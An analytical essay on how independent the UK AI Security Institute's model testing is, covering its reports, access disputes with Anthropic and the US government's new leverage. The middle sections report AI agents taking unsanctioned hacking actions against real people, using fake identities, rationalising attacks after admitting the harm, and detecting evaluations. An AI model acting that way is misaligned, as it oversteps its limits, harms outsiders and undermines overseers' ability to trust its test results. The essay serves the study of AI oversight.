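The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a more specific omission, UK AISI's biology findings. The official summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gives only US AISI's biology results and says that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

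US AISI's results were fairly mild. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, the model did about as well as the comparison models and usually much worse than human experts. When the institute gave it bioinformatics tools, it sometimes beat the experts.

Both institutes depended on Anthropic's consent, so this dependence doesn't explain why UK AISI withheld its biology findings while the other institute published its own. UK AISI did publish its finding about Claude's safeguards, which was the most embarrassing part of the report for Anthropic. This counts against the suspicion that its biology findings were worse than the other institute's and that it hid them for Anthropic's sake.

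US AISI had got past those safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and found that the safeguards it tested "can be routinely circumvented".

### Caveats and advance notice

The institutes qualified that finding by pointing out that other companies' systems had similar weaknesses, that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, and that people disagree about which requests are harmful. They also wrote that the results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks" and called all their findings preliminary.

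These qualifications are accurate, but they also discourage readers from concluding that Anthropic should have fixed the safeguards before releasing the model. How the testers report favourable results helps show whether they hedged out of tact. If they were mainly protecting companies, they would hedge unfavourable results heavily and state favourable ones without qualification.

UK AISI has also qualified its favourable findings. In November 2025 it reported finding no sabotage of safety research by three Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which the tests might not catch. In April 2026 it again found no unprompted sabotage, but pointed out that when sabotage was already under way, most of the tested models continued it in a small share of cases. Both warnings made Anthropic's models look less safe than the headline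 results did, which fits ordinary scientific caution much better than a wish to please Anthropic.

The companies also see findings before the public does. NIST confirms that the institutes shared theirs with Anthropic before it released the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes published them four weeks after the release.

Security researchers also usually warn a company about a flaw before they tell the public, so the company can fix it before criminals learn of it. UK AISI published work with the National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025 on how far this practice could suit AI safeguards. Advance notice threatens independence if the company can also change the wording or delay publication. NIST did not say in its summary who approved the final text, or whether Anthropic could ask for changes.

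### Other reasons for silence

The institute cites security as its reason for leaving results unpublished. Ilott and Leung wrote that results often contain sensitive material. This is convincing for biology, where a detailed report could show an attacker which model to use and for which steps. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold a bare score, or the fact that a test took place.

The institute has also cited intellectual property, according to TIME. This reason is harder to separate from dependence. A company may have a legitimate trade secret to protect, such as the design of a filter. But if the institute thinks the company is claiming too much as secret, it can't overrule the company, and the company can refuse access next time. A regulator with legal powers could decide for itself whether the public interest outweighed the secret.

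The weakness of current testing methods explains testers' cautious wording better than it explains their silence. Testers can't rule out every risk, so a careful report will sound lukewarm even when a model passed its tests. But they can still publish an uncertain result if they state how uncertain it is.

The institute doesn't decide on releases, so the absence of a report concluding that a company should have held a model back isn't evidence that the institute was afraid to criticise. *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, a government summary of the institute's work, describes its testing as independent and says its findings help to strengthen safeguards "in partnership with AI companies". A body that counts repaired flaws as successes has a good reason to tell the company about a flaw before telling the public, even if it isn't afraid of losing access.

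Ministers who want the big AI companies to invest in Britain may prefer that the institute not criticise those companies, whatever its testers think. TIME put the value of Britain's AI economy at £5.8 billion in 2023 and pointed out that the heads of these companies could expand that industry or withdraw from it. A legal right to test models would protect the institute if a company threatened to cut off access, but it would do little about ministers' wish for investment.

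The government's publicity is friendlier to the companies than some of the institute's findings. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the press release for the first Frontier AI Trends Report, acknowledges that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried, but ends the same sentence by saying that "huge strides are being made". Both statements may be true, but together they show how officials may soften a finding when they present it, without anyone having asked the testers to change it.

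### The reports on unsanctioned actions

In 2026 UK AISI published much harsher findings than the one about Claude's safeguards. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its hacking tests. It found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

The institute disclosed this a week later in its *Incident Report* and named the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 acted outside the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the five other models did so in none of their combined 44. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

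This is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem, because the institute could hardly have kept the incident secret. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public website where programmers share code, and the institute had to tell GitHub and the people affected.

UK AISI also reported its own mistakes. It had given the agents internet access and set up some of the tasks incorrectly, and it had no system for monitoring the runs live. It wrote that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". This admission shifts some of the blame away from the companies, but leaving it out would have been dishonest.

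Anthropic's public response was cooperative. It called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely and said it looked forward to "partnering with the UK AISI" on the incident (statement quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

The institute's later reports are better evidence, because it chose to do the work and could have published less. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI put the model through simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside its task. Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute published this result on 28 September and stated the criticism in the title, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026). A supply-chain attack targets software that other people rely on in order to reach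 those people.

The institute's August report on Mythos 5 had left open when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In October, the institute went considerably further in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reran parts of the incident in simulation, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking when the researchers let it continue the task.

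They concluded that the model had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it judged the evidence in whatever way let it finish its task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. Mythos 5 gave these more often than any other model in the comparison, and always in support of the view that the target was simulated.

UK AISI worked closely with Anthropic on this investigation. Its October report was still more severe than the one in August, though it should have been milder if close contact made the testers gentler. The institute had also been reminded in September that it could lose access, when it did not get an early version of Mythos 5.1.

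UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full records of the runs, while a larger group read versions with sensitive details removed. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on the full records. UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day, and the institute was also sharing the records with METR, an independent evaluator, for review. This improved on the 2025 arrangement because readers no longer had to rely on the company for the details.

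### Why did newer models behave better?

UK AISI and Anthropic could disagree in public because they published separately. The institute had built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each of eight models carried out every stage of an unsanctioned attack, up to trying to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs that reached the final stage |
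|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that improved alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues replied, in effect, that the newer models may have been better at noticing a test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercises were a test of its alignment, and the newer models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with a customer.

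The institute applied similar caution to OpenAI's model, where it worked in the company's favour. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up. If it believed that nothing was real, it may have behaved worse than it would in a genuine exercise, so its score of 32% may be too high. UK AISI's caveats therefore weakened the evidence from both Anthropic's good scores and OpenAI's bad one, as one would expect if the testers were following the evidence and not trying to please a particular company.

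The two explanations of Anthropic's improvement could both be true. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to know how Anthropic trained each model, and Järviniemi and colleagues list not knowing this as a limitation of their work. The institute was willing to challenge Anthropic's explanation, but it couldn't settle the question without those details from Anthropic.

In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2, tested before release, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes the problem look worse, because at that rate only about four runs in every 100 would pass without the model raising the possibility. If it misbehaved in 20% of those runs but never when it suspected a test, testers who did 100 runs would have about a 41% chance of seeing no misbehaviour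 (0.8^4).

The 96% figure weakens the reassurance that anyone, including Anthropic, can take from Mythos 5.2's good behaviour in tests, though it doesn't show that the model behaves badly when it detects no sign of a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also warn in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute published the post and the report while it still needed Anthropic's permission to test the next model.

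### Who gets criticised?

All eight models in the October comparison came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the posts UK AISI had listed by late October 2026 is devoted to testing a Google model, although the institute does test Google DeepMind's models. An outsider might suspect favouritism, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a research partnership with the institute.

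Access could also explain the gap. For the October study, the institute read each model's full written reasoning and turned off the filters that block hacking, both of which need the developer's cooperation. If a company grants less access, testers will have less to criticise. Anthropic and OpenAI may have received the harshest reports partly because they gave testers more access. This would give other companies a reason to grant less, and readers could easily mistake the milder reports for a better safety record.

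### How to tell reluctance from caution

Outsiders mostly see the tests that the institute chose to publish, so it is hard for them to tell whether that choice was biased. They could look for bias if the institute kept a public register of every test, listing the developer, the dates, the subjects covered and the reason for withholding anything. The institute could add the name of an unannounced model after its release.

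Suppose such a register listed ten finished tests with reassuring results and ten with unfavourable ones, and the institute had published nine of the reassuring results but only three of the unfavourable ones. If publication had nothing to do with the result, a split at least this favourable to reassuring results would happen only about 1% of the time. The institute might have withheld unfavourable results because it was afraid of the companies, or because those results are more likely to contain dangerous details. Comparing companies and subjects would help to separate the two explanations.

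| | Ordinary caution | Reluctance to offend |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects withheld | The same for every developer, mainly biology and weapons | Any subject in which an important developer did badly |
| Models that anyone can download | As much withheld as for closed models | Franker reports, because the institute doesn't need the developer's permission |
| Timing | Depends on the danger and on how long repairs take | Bad news waits until the institute has secured access to the next model |
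| Caveats | On good and bad results alike | Mostly on bad results |
| Changes after the company sees a draft | Corrections of fact, and dangerous details removed | Milder conclusions from the same evidence |

The comparison with downloadable models is already partly possible. In July 2026, UK AISI published results on the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it could test without asking their developers. If it published detailed biology results for models like these but not for Anthropic's or OpenAI's, security concerns would be a poor explanation for the difference.

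Changes to drafts would be the most direct evidence of reluctance. The institute already has some of these drafts, because its testers write headline statements for possible results in advance. If it published them with each final report, along with a list of the changes the company had asked for, outsiders could check whether the final wording was milder than the testers had planned for that result. A company that had objected only to errors and dangerous details would have little reason to oppose this.

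## What happens when the testers are refused a model?

A developer can prevent UK AISI from testing a model before launch by not handing it over. In 2024 the press reported that three of four leading developers had done this. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at hacking at the time, without British testing. Reporters then learned that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to let US agencies test new models first.

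### The missing models of 2024

In February 2024 the institute announced that it had started testing models before release, according to Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024). Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out that month, was probably one of them.

That spring Politico reported that most of the big developers were not taking part. According to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The newsletter gave the example of Claude 3, which Anthropic had just released and was then the most powerful language model open to the public.

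Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the company publicly, telling Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Repeated tests take up engineers' time, so this is a reasonable argument for governments to share the work. But the US institute didn't announce its first testing agreements until that August, and they were with OpenAI and Anthropic, not Meta.

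It isn't clear that the companies broke a promise. Sunak's wording in June 2023 left their commitment vague, as The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out at the time. In November he announced that companies and governments would work together to test new models before release, but this didn't oblige companies to hand over every new model either.

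People at the institute and at one of the companies privately told an online commentator that Politico was wrong and that other companies were sharing models too. Outsiders couldn't check this, because the institute keeps its work on unannounced models secret. A company that "has not shared" a model may have refused, may still be negotiating, or may never have been asked.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both overcome the obstacle, whatever it was, by the end of 2024, when the institute tested o1 and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model that a developer had kept from the institute before launch. But if Politico was right about Claude 3, Mythos 5.1 was only the first known case since Anthropic began sharing its models regularly.

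### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*. In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, they accused the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, although Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks.

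The letter was mainly a complaint about publication, so it is weak evidence that Google refused or delayed access. A developer can publish its safety report late after giving the institute a model in good time, or publish promptly after giving it the model too late for proper testing. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute received a model late unless the date of first access is published.

Late access, such as the few days the institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, can hinder testers almost as much as a refusal.

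### One model withheld, another tested

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale with filters that block dangerous hacking and biology requests. Claude Mythos 5.1 let vetted researchers do work that those filters would block. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of US organisations". The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

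Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest hacking model. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as "critical". UK AISI had tested Astra before release, but it did not get the other company's strongest hacking model.

About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear that only the US government would review the most advanced models in future. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The Cabinet Office did not criticise the company, and told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national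 borders".

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a similar experience. It began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

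A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. It is unclear when the White House first made the request, which makes it harder to tell why Anthropic had acted as it did three weeks earlier.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the hold, so American developers could again give Britain early access without defying the White House. The Straits Times repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), noting that Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately responded. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing before release would continue. The Telegraph credited the reversal to his lobbying, while Narayan credited it to a recent AI summit that King Charles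 hosted for ministers and technology executives.

Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but he also warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, with 40 days between its release and the report of the reversal. The institute also missed whatever testing time it would normally have had before release.

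### Did Anthropic withhold a second model?

In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts a second refusal by Anthropic within a month. On 22 September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI two smaller versions of GPT-6, called Sol and Luna. Kelly interprets the White House request as covering these models.

The evidence for a second refusal is weak. Neither company replied to Kelly, who relied on Politico's account of the request. Stan's report on the same account names only Mythos 5.1 as a model Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic may also have withheld Opus 5.5 from the institute, since it launched the model just before the request became public, but nobody has confirmed this.

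The institute had worked with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by 23 October, when Järviniemi and colleagues included them in their comparison of simulated attacks. The study needed Anthropic's cooperation, but it doesn't show when the institute first received either model.

The Next Web suggested in September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or the start of a policy. Anthropic released its next Mythos model, 5.2, on 9 November, and UK AISI had tested a version of it before release. This suggests that Mythos 5.1 was an exception, but it is only one launch, and it came after British ministers had lobbied for access.

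### Was it retaliation?

UK AISI published its report on Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions on 4 August, and Anthropic released the successor without a British test 28 days later. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic was punishing the institute for embarrassing it.

But much of what Anthropic did next is hard to explain if it withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish criticism. In September Anthropic wrote that it planned its own assessment of the records from the British test. That assessment, published in October, called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The institute's October report was harsher than its August one, which would have given Anthropic more reason to withhold Mythos 5.2, yet the institute still got that model before release.

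The restriction also applied much more widely than a grudge against one institute would explain. ENISA had only just begun testing Mythos 5 and had published no results for Anthropic to resent, but it didn't get Mythos 5.1 either. American control over access had also begun before the institute's criticism. In mid-July, before the incident of 28 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve releases.

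The White House explanation has two weak points. The first is that UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra. If the policy covered every new frontier model, UK AISI should have had to wait until the US had finished with it. US agencies may have finished early, OpenAI may have received the request only after giving Astra to UK AISI, or the administration may have applied its policy unevenly. Anthropic also had a particular reason to be careful, because the US had used export controls in June to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models.

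The second is Mythos 5, which the British tested even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected US organisations after a government review, according to eWeek. Its case may be more like that of Mythos 5.1 than it looks. Mythos 5 was out by June, and the institute's best-documented tests of it took place in late July. The institute may have had it earlier, but it is also possible that the Americans went first and the British got access some weeks after release. ITPro's evidence of earlier access doesn't settle this, because the April model it mentions was Mythos Preview. The US had finalised a new testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This could explain stricter treatment of Mythos 5.1, but the administration has not published the terms.

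The incident could also have contributed for a more innocent reason. eWeek reports that Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests afterwards while it tightened containment and monitoring, and a cautious company might not want to put a stronger model through a similar test a month later. But a pause on hacking tests would not explain why the institute missed the whole pre-release period, when it could have tested the model's knowledge of biology or its behaviour in a sealed simulation.

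On balance, the evidence suggests that American policy, rather than retaliation, explains the refusal. The policy accounts for the exclusion of other foreign testers, the request to both companies and the return of access after the reversal. Anthropic may have acted on an early request or anticipated what the administration wanted. The pause on hacking tests could have made the decision easier.

### What Britain lost

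Anthropic described the 5.1 models as having the strongest overall hacking abilities of any it had released. It judged that they were approaching its second tier of hacking risk but had not reached it. A model in that tier could carry out complete operations on its own and develop new attack methods. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card on the LessWrong forum, disputes this assessment and puts Mythos 5.1 roughly level with Astra. UK AISI was testing Astra at about the same time, so it could have tested both models on the same exercises and provided some independent evidence on the question before launch.

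Outside groups still tested the model before launch. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, assessed the model's abilities. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, spent 74 hours attacking the safeguards on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried about 6,700 prompts. Neither company found a universal jailbreak.

These results are reassuring about the public product, but they don't fully replace a British test. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and argued that UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. UK AISI had also found more than other outside testers when it attacked ChatGPT Agent in 2025. OpenAI had given it extra information for that work, but Anthropic might have done the same if UK AISI had tested Mythos 5.1.

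The institute could have started testing Fable 5.1 on the day it went on sale, as any customer could, but its tests of the public version's hacking ability would mostly have measured an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable's filters detect a dangerous hacking request, they pass it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this made Fable 5.1's scores on hacking tasks almost the same as those of Opus 4.8.

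| What testers want to know | Public Fable 5.1, from 1 September | Mythos 5.1 with Anthropic's cooperation, by 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the model at hacking? | Mostly hidden, because Opus 4.8 answers | Yes |
| Do the public filters hold? | Yes, but with no inside information and a risk of account bans | Only if testers can turn the public filters back on |
| Does the model attack targets outside its task? | Partly, because the filters may interrupt it | Yes, in simulation |
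| Should Anthropic delay or change the launch? | Too late | Too late |

Testing after release still provided much of the scientific evidence that earlier testing would have. In the October comparison, Mythos 5.1 almost never carried an unsanctioned attack through to the final stage, whereas Mythos 5 did so in most runs. Anthropic's own simulations had shown a much smaller improvement, with severely harmful actions falling from roughly 80% of runs for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because they cover different behaviour in different exercises. But until October, anyone who wanted to know how much the model had improved had to rely largely on Anthropic's figures.

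The British institute also published its result late, 52 days after the release of Mythos 5.1 and 17 days before Mythos 5.2 replaced that model. Readers therefore lacked the comparison for about three-quarters of the time that 5.1 was the newest Mythos model. The institute may have told the government or Anthropic what it had found before it published.

A test after release can't influence the launch. If UK AISI had found a serious weakness in August, Anthropic could have strengthened the filters on Fable 5.1 before release, whereas in October it could only have fixed a product already in use. The October results were reassuring on the behaviour they covered, so the delay probably did little harm in that area, but nobody could have known that on 1 September.

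The limited release of Mythos 5.1 reduced the danger. Only vetted US organisations could use this less restricted version, so a British criminal would have had to break Fable's filters, steal a Mythos account or steal the weights. But the limit also meant that British organisations could not use Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in their own systems. Narayan said in October that two government pilots using advanced AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Early access for testers would have helped officials judge how urgently to prepare for attackers with similar tools, though it would not have given hospitals or banks the model.

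### Would a legal right to test have helped?

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could address the kind of refusal Politico described in 2024 by requiring companies to let UK AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain. Under such a law, Meta could still have complained about duplicated work, but it could not have chosen the US institute instead.

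The same law would have worked less well in September 2026. Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so a rule based on sales in Britain would have applied only to Fable 5.1. Britain could have demanded the underlying model as a condition of selling Fable, but Anthropic would then have had to defy the White House, delay its British launch or leave the British market. Defying the White House would probably have been the most dangerous option for a company based in the US.

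Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expects more such conflicts. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and has called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal, which restored access within weeks, is some evidence against him. But ministers secured it by persuading the US administration, which could change its mind again before the next launch. A written agreement between the two governments could set a deadline for US agencies to finish their review and let the British begin. It would protect UK AISI against this kind of refusal better than a British statute alone, but only while Washington honoured it.

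## Has the US government's new leverage ended its dependence?

The US government could make British testers wait in September 2026 because it had gained a lot of influence over American AI companies that summer. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took both off the market. OpenAI then limited a launch at the government's request. So far the public record mostly shows the US using its power over releases, and contains much less about whether officials can decide what testers receive, though a government that can stop a launch should be able to insist on a good test.

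### From agreements to an executive order

In May 2026, CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI similar to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced that CAISI would test the companies' models before and after release, that evaluators from across government might take part, and that the agreements supported testing in classified environments. Testers in a classified facility could ask a model about a real weapon, which UK AISI's compromise with the companies had ruled out.

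On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

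The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does, so testers could have more than 30 days before a general launch.

The order also bars using this part to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department took a model off the market by another means.

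### How Anthropic's models left the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 pair, they were the same model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either one, inside or outside the US. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The ban also affected Anthropic itself, because many of its foreign-born employees needed the models for their work.

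The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that every one it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

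Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. But the company's claim about weaker models is specific enough for anyone with the report to check, and if it is right, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The administration had just disclaimed preclearance, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and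 Mythos 5*.

### OpenAI's limited launch

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later.

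OpenAI complied with a request even though its own model was under no export controls. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so the government's programme is "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, since it had been working with government testers for nearly two years. But its public reluctance makes it hard to believe it would have chosen the delay.

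Conner works for a liberal think tank, but people on the right have reached much the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as creating an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" in an interview with Semafor.

The legal basis for such a regime is uncertain. An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully impose preclearance without a supporting statute, and that the order cites none. Export controls do rest on existing law, but that law covers foreigners' access to technology, so a company that could reliably check its users' nationality might have kept selling to Americans.

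### Stopping a launch and controlling a test

Power over a release can help testers get better conditions. Officials can threaten to block a launch until the company hands over a particular version. A company with customers waiting will probably agree, but the threat has limits.

Being able to block a launch doesn't mean officials know what to ask for. They could demand a later checkpoint than the one testers received, but they would first have to learn that it exists and differs in a way that matters.

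Blocking a launch also has downsides for the government. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5, American organisations that were using it to find flaws in their own software lost access too. Officials might accept that loss over a suspected security hole, but they are much less likely to accept it because testers want another week or permission to fine-tune the model, and companies know this.

Testers can also get good conditions without any such power. In 2025 OpenAI chose to give UK AISI months of help from its engineers and model variants that lacked some safeguards, although the British government couldn't have stopped an OpenAI launch.

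### What can the government now require?

The public record contains no general rule that entitles American testers to any of the four things they need from a developer:

| What the developer supplies | What is publicly known | Known requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The version tested | Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release | None |
| A variant without safeguards | Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed | None |
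| Time | The order allows up to 30 days of early access | A maximum, but no minimum |
| Engineering help | Anthropic promised staff and computing power | None; one company's promise |

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, based on a leak, that officials at a White House meeting on 4 August encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions. If companies do this, testers should have fewer problems like those with the faulty copy of o1 in 2024. But a developer that wanted to give testers both a finished model and the full 30 days would have to stop changing the model a month before its partners got it.

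NIST said in May that developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with safeguards "reduced or removed". That wording allows for exceptions and for versions that still refuse some requests. The statement predates the order, so it describes what developers supplied under voluntary agreements. The order doesn't mention such versions, but they matter a good deal to its design. The NSA director uses hacking tests to decide which models are covered, and a capable model could fall below the threshold because it refused requests.

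A developer could give testers two days and still be within the order's "up to 30 days". The leaked account mentions a 30-day review period, which sounds more definite, but it doesn't make clear whether a participating company could offer less.

The government gained time in both of the summer's disputes by holding back a product. CAISI used part of the 18 days in June to test Anthropic's new safeguards, which is the clearest public example of power over a release leading to more testing. GPT-5.6's limited launch created another 12 days when testers could have worked before the model's general release, but the public record doesn't show how they used that time.

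On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work alongside them, and provide "a significant compute allocation". It also promised to share the new safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak, so that testers can check them independently. These commitments address several weaknesses in earlier tests, and their timing suggests that the controls helped to produce them. But Anthropic wrote that they partly reflected existing work and that it had been discussing the government's approach for ten weeks, so it might have made some of them anyway.

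The promise of earlier access applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security". Anthropic didn't say who decides whether a model qualifies. It called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers, which would at least stop a competitor from gaining an advantage by offering testers less.

### The testers' own position

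CAISI gained little from the government's new power. It was only peripherally involved in the decisions about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but its results apparently had little influence on what senior officials did. The report that led to the controls came from Amazon's researchers, so the government relied on a company for the crucial finding even in its most forceful intervention.

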